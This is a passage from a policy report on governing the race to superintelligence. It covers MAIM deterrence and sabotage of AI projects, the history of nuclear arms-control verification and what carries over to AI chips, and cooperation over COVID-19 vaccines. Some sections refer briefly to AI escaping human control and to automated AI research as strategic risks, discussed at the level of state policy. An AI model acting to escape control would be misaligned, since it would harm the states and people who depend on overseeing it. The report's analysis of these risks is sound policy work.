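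A decisive step towards superintelligence would also be harder to see, because it might be new software in a data centre that has been running for years. Mueller notes that a missile attack on an AI project would be obvious, but that the victim of quieter sabotage might never learn who was behind it. This makes it hard for a government to deter sabotage by threatening punishment.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses an economic model of the AI race to explain why the risk of losing control of a superintelligence may deter nobody, even though one that escaped would harm its own builder. This harm would not depend on anyone retaliating, whereas under MAD an attacker suffers because its victim retaliates.

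Suppose, as a simplified illustration, that deploying the system has a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in which each state loses 100, whoever deploys it. If there is no catastrophe, the first state to deploy gains 10 and the other gains nothing. The first state expects a result of −45, while a state that waits for its rival to deploy expects −50. With a loss of 1,000 instead, the expected results are −495 and −500, so going first is still better by 5. The size of the loss does not affect the comparison, as in Abraham and colleagues' model once a rival has accelerated. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which states deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

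The harm from a nuclear war does not cancel out in this way, because a state that refrains from attacking can usually expect to avoid the war. Tan assumes that the AI race is already under way and that the rival will deploy if it can. If one state's restraint made its rival wait, or gave both more time for safety work, the danger would again affect the state's decision. This is why Roussel and colleagues find that states pause when the expected harm is great enough. So the risk of losing control of AI deters a government only if it believes that holding back will make the catastrophe less likely. Tan suggests sharing the prize to make it smaller, so that coming second is less of a disaster.

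### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The closest proposed equivalent to MAD is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI) describe in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a government's survival if the rival lost control of it, and would let the rival dominate everyone else if it kept control. A government that sees a rival approaching superintelligence will therefore act to disable the project, and the rival, expecting this, will not attempt it. Sabotage would range from covert interference to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of possible AI regimes, suggests that something like MAIM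 may be the default.

Under MAD, a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM, a state threatens to attack a rival's AI project before it is finished. Mazarr objects that this inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept the difference and compare MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They want MAIM to hold for some years, until states can move to a more verifiable arrangement. They add that it works even if nobody can identify the saboteur, because the project stops anyway. The sabotage may succeed, but the victim still has to decide whether to retaliate and against whom, and a wrong guess could start a war.

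The proposal includes measures to make such a standoff safer. Governments would discuss which activities they would not tolerate and how their responses would escalate. They would place data centres away from cities, avoid fortifying them in ways that looked like preparing to seek dominance, and gradually open them to verification. A heavily fortified data centre would act much like a missile shield, because it would free its owner from the other side's threat.

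### Seeing the bid in time

MAIM can work only if a government notices its rival's bid before the bid succeeds. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose to watch for what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without human researchers. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that foreign intelligence services could follow progress closely enough, because chips and data centres are an unreliable guide when a better algorithm can matter just as much. Senior American officials said they were surprised in January 2025 by R1, a model that DeepSeek had built at much lower cost than its American rivals. Work spread over many laboratories is hard to follow, and an agency that spies on a rival's progress can also steal the results.

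A missed project could give the rival a monopoly, while a false alarm could lead to an unprovoked attack. Even an intelligence service that rarely missed a real bid for a monopoly could raise more false alarms than true ones. Suppose a rival is making such a bid in 5 per cent of the periods in which a government watches it, and warning signs appear in 90 per cent of those periods and 10 per cent of the others. Over 1,000 periods, there would be 45 true alarms and 95 false ones, so a government that attacked at every alarm would be wrong about two times in three.

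The red line is also unclear. *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis's analysis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that a model trained to write better software will probably be better at AI research too, and that developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will do. A state could approach full automation in small steps, none of which would clearly justify an attack. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI coding agents are already crucial to building AI. Abecassis also finds the proposal circular, because governments are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they may not know when to carry out the threat.

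Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years between a recursion and superintelligence, long enough to respond. They also argue that deterrence does not need an exact line. American generals have said that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested where that threshold lies. But a country would notice a serious attack on its power grid at once, and a government can leave its threshold vague if both sides can see the damage. An automated research project might show few outward signs, and a government can use the months before superintelligence to respond only if it recognises that a recursion has begun.

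### Whether sabotage would stop the project

Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are easy targets. The data centres are huge and give off a lot of heat, so they are hard to put underground. Security at most laboratories is poor, and the supply of advanced chips depends on a few firms. Protecting all of this would take years and divert money from research. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr disagree in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). As Mazarr restates their objection, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

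Lesser attacks might cause only a delay. MIRI points out that developers can restart a damaged training run from an earlier copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but both projects continued at a slower pace. A few games are weak evidence about real governments, but they suggest that sabotage could become a routine setback in the race.

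States can also protect their projects. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, favours deterrence over racing but warns that deterrence would become dangerously unstable if AI projects could resist cyberattack and covert sabotage, because only the threat of missile strikes would remain. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state which fortifies its projects and refuses to negotiate has revealed its intentions. That inference is unsafe, because a company would strengthen its security in many of the same ways to keep criminals or terrorists from stealing its model weights.

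Some governments might not want to sabotage their rivals. Mueller suggests that China's leaders could be content for the Americans to reach AGI first if they expected to copy the technology and make better use of it. Sabotage would then slow the research they hoped to learn from.

### Whether the threat would deter

Even reliable sabotage might not deter a determined government. Rehman and colleagues note that a state which halts its own programme loses about as much as a state whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well try. Suppose halting is worth 0 and winning the race is worth 10, ignoring the project's cost. If sabotage succeeds nine times in ten and does no other harm, an attempt is worth 1 on average, which is better than halting. For halting to be the better choice, successful sabotage must cause a further loss of more than about 1.1, or more than 10 if it succeeds only half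 the time.

MIRI expects this gap to push governments towards threatening targets unrelated to AI, and so towards a wider war. Timing adds to the danger because, Mazarr argues, a state that reached superintelligence before the attack could prevent it. Each side would then have a reason to build superintelligence quickly and to strike early, on evidence that both know is poor.

In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja claim less for MAIM than its name suggests. They say it would be useful even if it only slowed a rival, steered it away from the riskiest methods and forced it to spend money on protection. They also argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. If governments are going to sabotage each other anyway, it is better for them to explain beforehand what would provoke them. This is a fair answer to much of the criticism, but it depends on governments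 already expecting one state to gain a sudden monopoly. Mazarr sees little sign that American or Chinese leaders think this way. If they do not, making MAIM official policy could lead them to see an ordinary data centre as a reason for war.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a game-theoretic study for RAND, partly supports each side. In its model, the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but in a single round each does best by sabotaging the other. Adding repeated rounds, powerful new weapons and pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry less stable. So rational governments might well end up sabotaging each other, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, but the result would not be a calm standoff. Root finds that conditions for cooperation could appear once the model includes dangers that accumulate for both countries, such as misuse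 and loss of control.

### Protecting AI programmes instead

Other recent proposals include the ability to survive an attack, which is part of MAD but missing from MAIM. A country that expects to recover from an attack and keep up with its rival has less reason to strike first. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to slow anyone down. Mazarr would add formal American and Chinese promises not to attack each other's AI programmes.

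These measures could make war less likely, but they would leave both countries free to build a dangerous system and could make a later agreement harder to verify. Mazarr suggests hiding and dispersing parts of the AI infrastructure as well as defending it, but the verifier in the reference case has to know where the chips are. Hiding weapons interfered less with verification for the superpowers, because they could count each other's missile submarines in port even though they couldn't find them at sea, whereas a data centre stays where its owner has declared it.

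## How nuclear arms control was verified

Governments have usually found it easiest to limit weapons that they can count from outside. Between the world wars, for example, the Washington and London naval treaties capped the size, guns and total tonnage of large warships, and needed no inspections. Coe and Vaynman note that a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and that the British Admiralty was confident it would soon hear of a new one. Spies might miss a small excess in tonnage, but the Admiralty thought this would make little difference.

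The same powers tried and failed to limit aircraft and armies. A factory could switch from airliners to bombers, and conscription gave a country a large reserve of trained men. Close inspection could have dealt with both problems. The Allies had supervised Germany's disarmament after the First World War, and even the French, who favoured strict treatment of Germany, admitted that it had worked. But the British and Americans did not want foreigners inspecting their own forces. AI chips resemble the aircraft factories more than the battleships, because they too can switch easily between permitted and forbidden work.

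### Counting missiles from space

In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing their strategic nuclear forces, the missiles and bombers that could reach each other's homeland, but could not agree. In 1972 they signed a similar agreement, SALT I, which capped offensive missiles, alongside the ABM Treaty. Coe and Vaynman attribute the different outcomes to satellite photography. SALT I covered missiles in silos, fixed underground launchers that are easy to see from above, and by 1972 each side's satellites were good enough to count them. In the inequality for a closed deal, this raised τ, the chance of detecting a violation, enough to outweigh the temptation to cheat.

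The change in the missile balance was probably part of the explanation, along with better satellites. In 1964 the United States had several times as many long-range missiles as the Soviet Union, so a freeze would have kept the Soviets well behind. By 1972 they had caught up. Satellites mattered because the Soviet Union feared espionage and refused to admit inspectors, as Baker recounts in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). Verification therefore had to rely on national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and other intelligence tools.

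The two governments made this kind of spying easier by promising not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide weapons from them. In practice, this ruled out jamming a satellite or putting nets over mobile missiles. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a nuclear disarmament research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, finds ten promises of non-interference and seven bans on concealment in its database of arms control agreements, all in treaties between two states. The reference case is also a treaty between two states, so its negotiators would have a direct precedent for a promise not to disguise data centres.

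### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Crews could move these missiles on vehicles at night, so satellites alone could not show that all of them were gone. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspecting almost any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused because it thought the Americans would use the inspections to study its other weapons. American officials eventually concluded they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about American stealth and radar technology.

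In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States asked for intrusive inspections at only one missile factory. It had also developed a sensor for the factory gate that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles from the same plant. Soviet leaders decided that their generals had been resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the transparency–security trade-off was severe in the first round but mild in the second. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985, so the talks also fit Vaynman's argument that political change makes rivals willing to try intrusive verification. The two explanations are compatible, because a new leader may be more willing to reconsider what inspectors could learn.

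Under the INF Treaty and START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, the superpowers monitored a total of three current or former missile assembly plants in each other's territory. According to Baker, 30 monitors lived beside a plant and guarded its perimeter without going in. Any object big enough to contain a banned missile had to leave through a designated gate, where the monitors could measure, weigh or, if necessary, X-ray it.

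START I and its successor, New START, also required each party to give the other a regularly updated list of its missiles and bombers and their locations. Inspectors then visited declared bases to check the list. The INF Treaty and the two START treaties set annual quotas of between 10 and 28 inspections.

A base-by-base list of missiles is harder to fake than a national total. Suppose a state declares how many missiles it keeps at each of 50 bases, but holds more than it declared at five of them. If inspectors visited ten bases chosen at random, they would have about a 69 per cent chance of reaching at least one of the five. Visiting another ten the next year, again chosen at random from all 50, would raise the chance to about 90 per cent. If the state had declared only a national total, inspectors would have had to visit most of its bases to prove the total wrong.

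The treaties also needed rules for counting warheads, because one missile can carry several. START I assigned each type of missile a number of warheads, regardless of how many a particular missile carried. Under New START, inspectors counted the warheads directly, though the host could cover them to hide their design. New START also reduced the kinds of inspection to two and dropped the resident monitors, reportedly because they were expensive and not very useful.

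Some choices about verification had little to do with detecting violations. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, thought exchanging missile-test data was no longer necessary, but senators insisted on keeping it. START I let either party suspend almost all inspections and exchanges if it dispersed its forces in a crisis, because neither government would accept verification that might help the other find its weapons just before a war.

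### Keeping accounts of nuclear material

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, requires states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency's checks, called safeguards, track uranium and plutonium instead of finished weapons. Baker notes that obtaining weapon-usable material is the hardest step in building a bomb. Uranium and plutonium are also radioactive and fairly rare, which makes them unusually easy to track.

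A state declares its nuclear facilities and keeps accounts of the material in each one. The basic sum is the same as in any stockroom:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If a plant starts with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 100 and ships 90, it should have 510 left. If inspectors find only 502, the plant has to explain the missing 8 kilograms, which the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one weapon. For highly enriched uranium, the IAEA's figure is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Critics think a bomb could be made with between an eighth and a half of these amounts.

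Inspectors can't measure everything precisely, so they combine rough and exact methods. A state with 1,000 cans, each holding a kilogram of plutonium, could divert 8 kilograms by emptying eight cans or by taking ten grams from each of 800. To have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of the eight empty cans, inspectors would have to check about 250 at random, but a quick weighing of each would be enough. If the state had taken ten grams from each of 800 cans, checking two random cans would detect it 96 per cent of the time, provided the instruments could detect a loss of 1 per cent. For the most sensitive material, the IAEA aims to detect a diversion 90 to 95 per cent of the time.

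The IAEA typically inspects every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. It tries to return before a state could turn missing material into a weapon, although critics say modern enrichment has made some of the intervals too long. Even monthly inspections would be too infrequent for a site with 100,000 H100s, which could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP between two visits.

Between visits, the agency relies on cameras and tamper-indicating seals. An intact seal on a container means nobody has opened it, so inspectors can reuse their last count without measuring the contents again. During and after construction, inspectors also compare buildings with the floor plans the state has submitted and look for alterations that could help hide a diversion.

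These measures test whether a declaration is correct, but they do much less to show that it is complete. Baker and colleagues take this distinction from the IAEA for their own scheme. The original safeguards agreements covered known facilities, and the agency gained much wider powers only after inspectors had missed Iraq's secret programme. Under an Additional Protocol, which each state has to accept separately, inspectors can request access to almost any location and wipe surfaces to collect stray particles of nuclear material.

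The IAEA still depends on national intelligence agencies for tips about where to look, and it can take a long time to reach conclusions. For 2021 it reported that it was still evaluating whether there was undeclared material or activity in 60 of the 132 states with both kinds of agreement.

### Listening for explosions

Governments can verify a ban on nuclear tests largely from abroad, because an explosion sends waves through the ground, the sea and the air. In 1963 the superpowers could not agree on how many inspections an underground ban would need, so the Partial Test Ban Treaty covered only tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban all nuclear tests, but it has not entered into force because several of the states that must ratify it have not done so.

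Its monitoring system operates anyway. Baker says it has about 300 sensor stations, and the Alva Myrdal Centre says it has 337 facilities in total. Some stations detect vibrations in the ground, sound in the ocean or very low-pitched sound in the air. Analysts compare the signals from several stations to locate the source, as they do with earthquakes. Other stations filter the air for radioactive particles, and analysts run wind models backwards to estimate where the particles came from.

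The system detected all six of North Korea's known tests. If the treaty were in force, inspectors could also visit a suspicious site with the approval of 30 of the 51 members of its executive council. Without such inspections, some disputes are hard to settle. American officials have accused China of resuming nuclear tests, and the two governments discussed the accusation quietly during 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

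### How well the systems worked

Baker counts each serious violation that went undetected as a major failure. By that standard, the strongest verification system of each kind has had no known major failure. These systems are IAEA safeguards with an Additional Protocol, the verification of the INF and START treaties, and the test-ban network. A few states are known to have attempted serious violations under them, and verifiers detected each attempt.

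The record is encouraging, but it is short and would not include a perfectly hidden violation. Iran is the only known case of a state apparently pursuing a nuclear weapon under an Additional Protocol, and inspectors did find traces of undeclared nuclear activity there. In the three missile treaties, the only allegation of a serious secret violation came 26 years after the INF Treaty took effect, when the United States accused Russia of developing and testing a banned missile. Baker tentatively judges that American monitoring was adequate. Neither superpower is widely thought to have kept far more strategic weapons than it was allowed, but this could be because verification deterred cheating or because neither wanted to cheat.

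The weaker systems did worse. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities that the original safeguards failed to reveal, though none of the four acquired a weapon. The negotiators of those safeguards had assumed, among other things, that intelligence agencies would find and report any secret plants. Even when a breach was detected, the agreement did not necessarily collapse. Egel and Vaynman (2021) point out in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that the Soviet Union broke the ABM Treaty by building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, yet the treaty survived and the superpowers went on to negotiate the INF Treaty.

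The Alva Myrdal Centre's data show that strong verification is unusual. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) score 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as the number of verification measures, the depth of inspectors' access and whether inspections happen automatically. START I scores 58.7, New START 56.8 and the INF Treaty 53.7. Agreements on more dangerous weapons score about 14 points higher on average, with large exceptions such as the Biological Weapons Convention, which scores 18.8. It has no formal inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it, as *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recounts.

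These scores depend on weights the researchers chose, and they measure how much verification an agreement provides for, not how well it works. Wan and colleagues think the American and Soviet treaties score highly because each side had the same incentive and ability to demand strict verification from the other. The United States and China might be in a similar position, though the American lead in compute makes them less evenly matched.

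*Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026), examines who carries out inspections under the same 31 agreements. In 58 of the 61 verification measures in bilateral treaties, the parties inspect each other. But international bodies carry out nine of the 13 measures for challenge inspections, which let a verifier demand access to a place it finds suspicious. So there is plenty of precedent for American and Chinese officials to visit each other's declared data centres, but much less for them to visit undeclared sites.

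### The end of New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, and no agreement has replaced it. Its inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Trump turned down President Putin's offer to keep observing the main limits while the two countries negotiated, and his administration called for a new kind of arms control that includes China. Two days after the expiry, Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) discussed a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months.

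Negotiations had still not begun by December. Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that they announced no arms control talks and no timetable. The United States and China last held arms control talks in November 2023, and the Arms Control Association reports that China declined to continue them because of American arms transfers to Taiwan.

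The decline in verified arms control began well before 2026. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. They think such agreements need some mutual trust when both sides feel vulnerable. Egel and Vaynman argue instead that each side only has to believe the other sees a benefit in the deal, and they note that the superpowers negotiated the INF Treaty while relations were tense. If Egel and Vaynman are right, poor relations between the United States and China do not by themselves rule out an AI agreement. But its negotiators would have no working American–Russian inspections to copy, and few officials with recent experience of them.

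### What carries over to AI

Many people have proposed an "IAEA for AI", usually without discussing how the agency works. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 of the agency's tools with possible counterparts for AI and discusses three in detail. The table in this section includes those three, along with tools from the missile treaties and test bans.

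| Nuclear tool | Closest counterpart for AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring fissile material | Counting AI chips | The count does not show what the chips computed |
| Counting silos from space | Finding data centres from space | The building hides the number and type of chips |
| Serial numbers on missiles | Serial numbers on chips | Inspectors have to rule out counterfeits |
| Seals on containers | Tamper-evident enclosures for chips | Chips can keep computing behind an intact seal |
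| List of material at a facility | List of hardware at a data centre | Someone must have the power to demand it |
| Voluntary reports by states | Voluntary reports by AI companies | Companies choose what to reveal |
| Database of public information | The same, for models and chips | Secret projects leave few public records |
| Wiping surfaces for particles | None | A computation leaves no such residue |
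| Test-ban sensor network | None | A training run sends out no comparable signal |

Krawec rates the public database as the most feasible of the three tools. The IAEA already has one, which collects news, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day for analysts to check, and independent researchers could build one for AI without any government's permission. Voluntary reporting comes next, since AI companies already publish documents about their models' abilities and risks. Krawec ranks the hardware list last, assuming that it needs an international body with the power to demand it. It may be easier for two governments to exchange lists directly and send their own inspectors, as under the missile treaties. Each government would still need the legal power to obtain the information from private companies.

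Chips are the best counterpart to fissile material because inspectors can check stocks of them against records. They can compare a site's purchases, sales and scrapped units with the chips on its racks, and any chip that has been moved elsewhere will be missing from the count. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of methods for verifying AI agreements suggests START-style visits in which inspectors count chips, look for tampering and install cameras. But unlike plutonium, which has to leave storage to become a weapon, a chip can take part in a forbidden training run without leaving its rack. Stock checks fail completely for model weights, because someone can copy them and leave the original in place.

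SALT I worked because a silo held one missile and took a long time to build. A data centre is a less reliable unit to count, because its operator can replace the chips with faster ones without changing how the building looks. Negotiators could adapt START I's approach to warheads by assigning each type of chip a fixed computing speed and multiplying by the number of chips. This would give an upper limit on what a site could do, but a government might object that it counts ordinary commercial work as part of a frontier project.

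A seal would work well on chips in storage. If the chips were in use, a seal could show only that nobody had moved or altered them, so the verifier would also need a trustworthy record of what they had been used for. Baker suggests keeping that record on the chip itself, in a log that would reveal any attempt to change it.

The tools used to verify nuclear agreements cannot measure what a finished AI model can do. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and identify traces of uranium without being as capable as the state they are inspecting, whereas testing an advanced AI system's abilities may require expertise close to its developer's. This is a serious objection to agreements that limit capabilities, but it applies less to the reference case, where the duty to declare a training run depends on how much compute it uses.

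Baker is cautiously optimistic about verifying rules on large training runs. If engineers can find affordable ways to check chips without exposing their owners' secrets, the remaining problems would resemble ones that governments overcame in nuclear arms control. States have accepted foreign inspectors near their most sensitive weapons, and Baker roughly estimates that inspecting data centres would cost no more than nuclear safeguards. But Baker compares the problems one at a time, matching each to a nuclear agreement that coped with something at least as difficult. An AI agreement would have to deal with them all at once, and Baker accepts that governments have so far given AI a lower priority than nuclear weapons.

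Baker also advises starting with a limited verification system, since all the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones. The superpowers inspected intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones, and the IAEA began with research reactors before it covered whole countries. But expansion was slow where the original agreement didn't provide for it. Each state had to accept the Additional Protocol separately, and many still had not when Baker wrote, more than 30 years after the discovery of Iraq's programme.

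## COVID-19 vaccines and outbreak reporting as tests of cooperation

International cooperation against COVID-19 was mixed, although cooperating against a pandemic might seem easier than controlling nuclear arms. A pandemic threatens every country and no government wants one, whereas in nuclear arms control, rival governments limited weapons they had built to use against each other. After COVID-19 broke out in the Chinese city of Wuhan in late 2019, scientists and companies from different countries worked together and had vaccines ready within about a year. Governments then competed for the doses, and years later they still disagreed about how honestly China had reported the outbreak.

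### Inventing the vaccines

Researchers published the virus's genetic sequence before the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020. The sequence let laboratories start designing a vaccine without a sample of the virus. Jit, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-country collaboration in responding to global infectious disease threats*, cite an analysis of scientific articles from the first five months of 2020, which found that a larger share than usual came from international collaborations. American and Chinese researchers worked together despite poor relations between their governments.

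Companies also found partners abroad. The German firm BioNTech worked with Pfizer, and AstraZeneca with the University of Oxford. Regulators in the European Union, the United States and Canada shared data during their vaccine reviews, which sped up approval. Much of the scientific effort went ahead without formal coordination between governments, according to *The Challenges Revealed by COVID-19*, a chapter of an American Academy of Arts & Sciences report by the political scientist Jennifer Welsh.

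Most of the money, however, came from national programmes. America's Operation Warp Speed put well over $10 billion into vaccines, treatments and tests. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), a foundation that pools money from several donors, had far less to spend. Jit and colleagues accept that the United States and Britain, which acted alone, may appear to have done better than the joint efforts, but point out that only large, rich countries can afford to act alone.

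Science was easier to share than vaccines because many people can use the same knowledge without using it up. Its owner can still keep it secret or patent it, and owners held back more when the knowledge was worth money. India and South Africa asked for a temporary waiver of vaccine patents so that more factories could make the vaccines, but several rich countries refused, as the Atlantic Council's *What vaccine nationalism and diplomacy tell us about future pandemics* recounts.

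### Sharing the doses

In earlier pandemics, rich countries had taken most of the first vaccines. International health organisations set up COVAX in April 2020 to prevent a repeat. Governments would pool their orders, and COVAX would sign advance purchase agreements with several manufacturers before anyone knew which vaccines would work, so that every member would have a share in whichever ones succeeded. Richer members would pay for their own doses, and donors would fund doses for 92 poorer countries. COVAX had 193 participants, according to *COVAX Facility and AMC Formative Review and Baseline Study* (Cooper, Jain and colleagues, 2023), an independent evaluation for Gavi, the vaccine alliance that ran the scheme.

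COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, including 950 million to poorer countries. Deliveries began early in the year but stayed small for six months. More than 309 million doses arrived in December alone, according to a UNICEF tally reported in Press Herald (2022).

| Date | Doses delivered so far | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Over 30 million | Atlantic Council |
| Early December 2021 | 617 million | American Academy of Arts & Sciences |
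| 30 December 2021 | About 910 million | Press Herald |
| March 2023 | 1.9 billion | Cooper and colleagues |

The scheme therefore delivered less than half of its target for 2021. It came much closer to its target for the poorer countries, which received 833 million doses, but most of these arrived late in the year. Cooper and colleagues find that the earlier shortage seriously harmed those countries' vaccination campaigns. By the end of December, about 70 per cent of people in high-income countries had completed a first course of vaccination, compared with 4 per cent in low-income countries.

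Those countries would probably have done even worse without COVAX, which supplied 79 per cent of the vaccines that reached its low-income members in 2021. RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025) puts COVAX's share of all doses distributed worldwide at almost 13 per cent. By the end of 2023, 57 per cent of people in the 92 poorer countries had completed a first course, but in low-income countries only 36 per cent had received at least one dose. By then, supply was no longer the main obstacle. Health services lacked staff and money, some doses arrived close to their expiry date, and many people did not want the vaccine.

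### Early orders and export bans

Rich countries reserved about half of the early vaccine supply before it was produced. By 15 November 2020, governments had reserved 7.48 billion doses, 51 per cent of them for high-income countries with 14 per cent of the world's population, according to a Johns Hopkins study that Medical Xpress (2020) reported. High-income countries had therefore reserved more than six times as many doses per person as the rest of the world. *“No Regrets” Purchasing in a pandemic* notes that some rich countries had ordered about five doses per person by August 2020, before regulators had licensed any vaccine.

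Shao (2024), in *Hoarding Vaccines or Hedging Vaccine R&D Risks?*, rejects the charge of hoarding. Shao argues that there was little point in storing vaccines that lasted only three to six months, and that governments ordered from several companies to insure themselves against failed trials. Suppose a country orders all it needs from one company, whose candidate vaccine has a 50 per cent chance of working. Placing the same order with each of four such companies raises its chance of getting a vaccine to about 94 per cent, but if all four succeed it will have four times what it needs. This is a reasonable defence of the buyers' motives, but those motives made little difference to the countries waiting behind them.

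Governments also restricted vaccine exports. The Serum Institute of India was COVAX's most important supplier for poorer countries. India had exported about 66 million doses to nearly 100 countries when a severe second wave of infections began, and it banned exports in mid-April 2021, according to *Comparison of COVID-19 Vaccine Policies in Italy, India, and South Africa*. Richer countries imposed restrictions too. *“You Shall Not Pass” without a Jab* mentions 250,000 doses that Italy blocked from export to Australia, and an order that President Trump signed in December 2020 to give Americans priority for vaccines made in the United States. COVAX had contracts with manufacturers, but these gave it little protection when the manufacturers' own governments restricted exports.

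Gavi attributes the shortfall of more than a billion doses to early buying by rich countries, the halt to India's exports and possibly the low priority some manufacturers gave COVAX. Cooper and colleagues add that COVAX's designers had expected rich countries to buy vaccines separately, but not so many or so aggressively. RTI International advises designers of future schemes to assume that rich countries will do so again. An earlier review, described in Health Policy Watch's *COVAX, the Global COVID-19 Vaccine Platform, was ‘Too Ambitious’*, suggests concentrating on a smaller group of the poorest countries.

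Rivalry sometimes made governments more generous with vaccines. In early 2021 China was sending about 60 per cent of its vaccine production abroad, by its own account, mostly to countries in its Belt and Road investment programme. The United States, India, Japan and Australia responded by promising a billion doses for Asia and the Pacific. But *International Cooperation Failures in the Face of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Welsh, 2022) finds that donations did not go mainly to the countries with the most cases or the most people, and concludes that foreign policy strongly influenced who received them.

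### Reporting an outbreak

Governments must report outbreaks under the International Health Regulations, a binding agreement that WHO's members revised in 2005 after the SARS epidemic. A government must assess an urgent outbreak within 48 hours, then notify WHO within another 24 hours if the outbreak could become an international emergency. When WHO hears of an outbreak from another source, such as a journalist, it can ask the government to confirm the report and should get a first reply within a day. Governments must also maintain the laboratories and staff they need to detect outbreaks, though many do not.

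The head of WHO can declare an emergency over a government's objection. But WHO staff cannot enter a country, visit a laboratory or take samples without the government's permission, so they depend heavily on what it chooses to tell them.

A country can suffer serious harm for reporting an outbreak honestly. In November 2021 South Africa promptly reported a new variant, Omicron, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. Welsh notes that governments may under-report outbreaks to avoid such restrictions, or because they fear that outside scrutiny would harm national security or public order.

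WHO first learned of the Wuhan outbreak from press reports and from ProMED, an online service where health professionals share news of outbreaks. When WHO asked, China confirmed the outbreak and continued to supply information, as the regulations required, but the regulations did not require it to share genetic sequences. In Welsh's account, the most serious problem was China's slow release of data on whether the virus spread between people. WHO officials were publicly praising China at the time. According to an Associated Press investigation, some WHO staff were privately worried, and the organisation hoped that praise would encourage China to share more.

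An independent panel later criticised WHO for being slow to convene its emergency committee, declare an emergency and warn that the virus could spread between people. Yet when Welsh wrote, no government had formally accused China of breaking the regulations or used the regulations' dispute procedure. Welsh attributes this partly to self-interest, because the next pandemic could begin anywhere and a government that demands compensation now might later have to pay it. The influenza virus behind the 2009 pandemic, for instance, was first detected in the United States.

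The search for the virus's origin showed how little WHO can do without a member state's consent. In early 2021, international experts worked with Chinese scientists in Wuhan. Officials called the investigation independent, but Welsh points out that no inquiry under WHO can be fully independent of its member states. In May 2021 President Biden ordered American intelligence agencies to investigate, and the United States asked WHO for another study, which China rejected. A WHO expert group reported in June 2025 that most of the available evidence pointed to an animal source. The group could not rule out a laboratory accident, because China had not supplied the information the group had requested about early patients, animals sold in markets and safety at Wuhan's laboratories.

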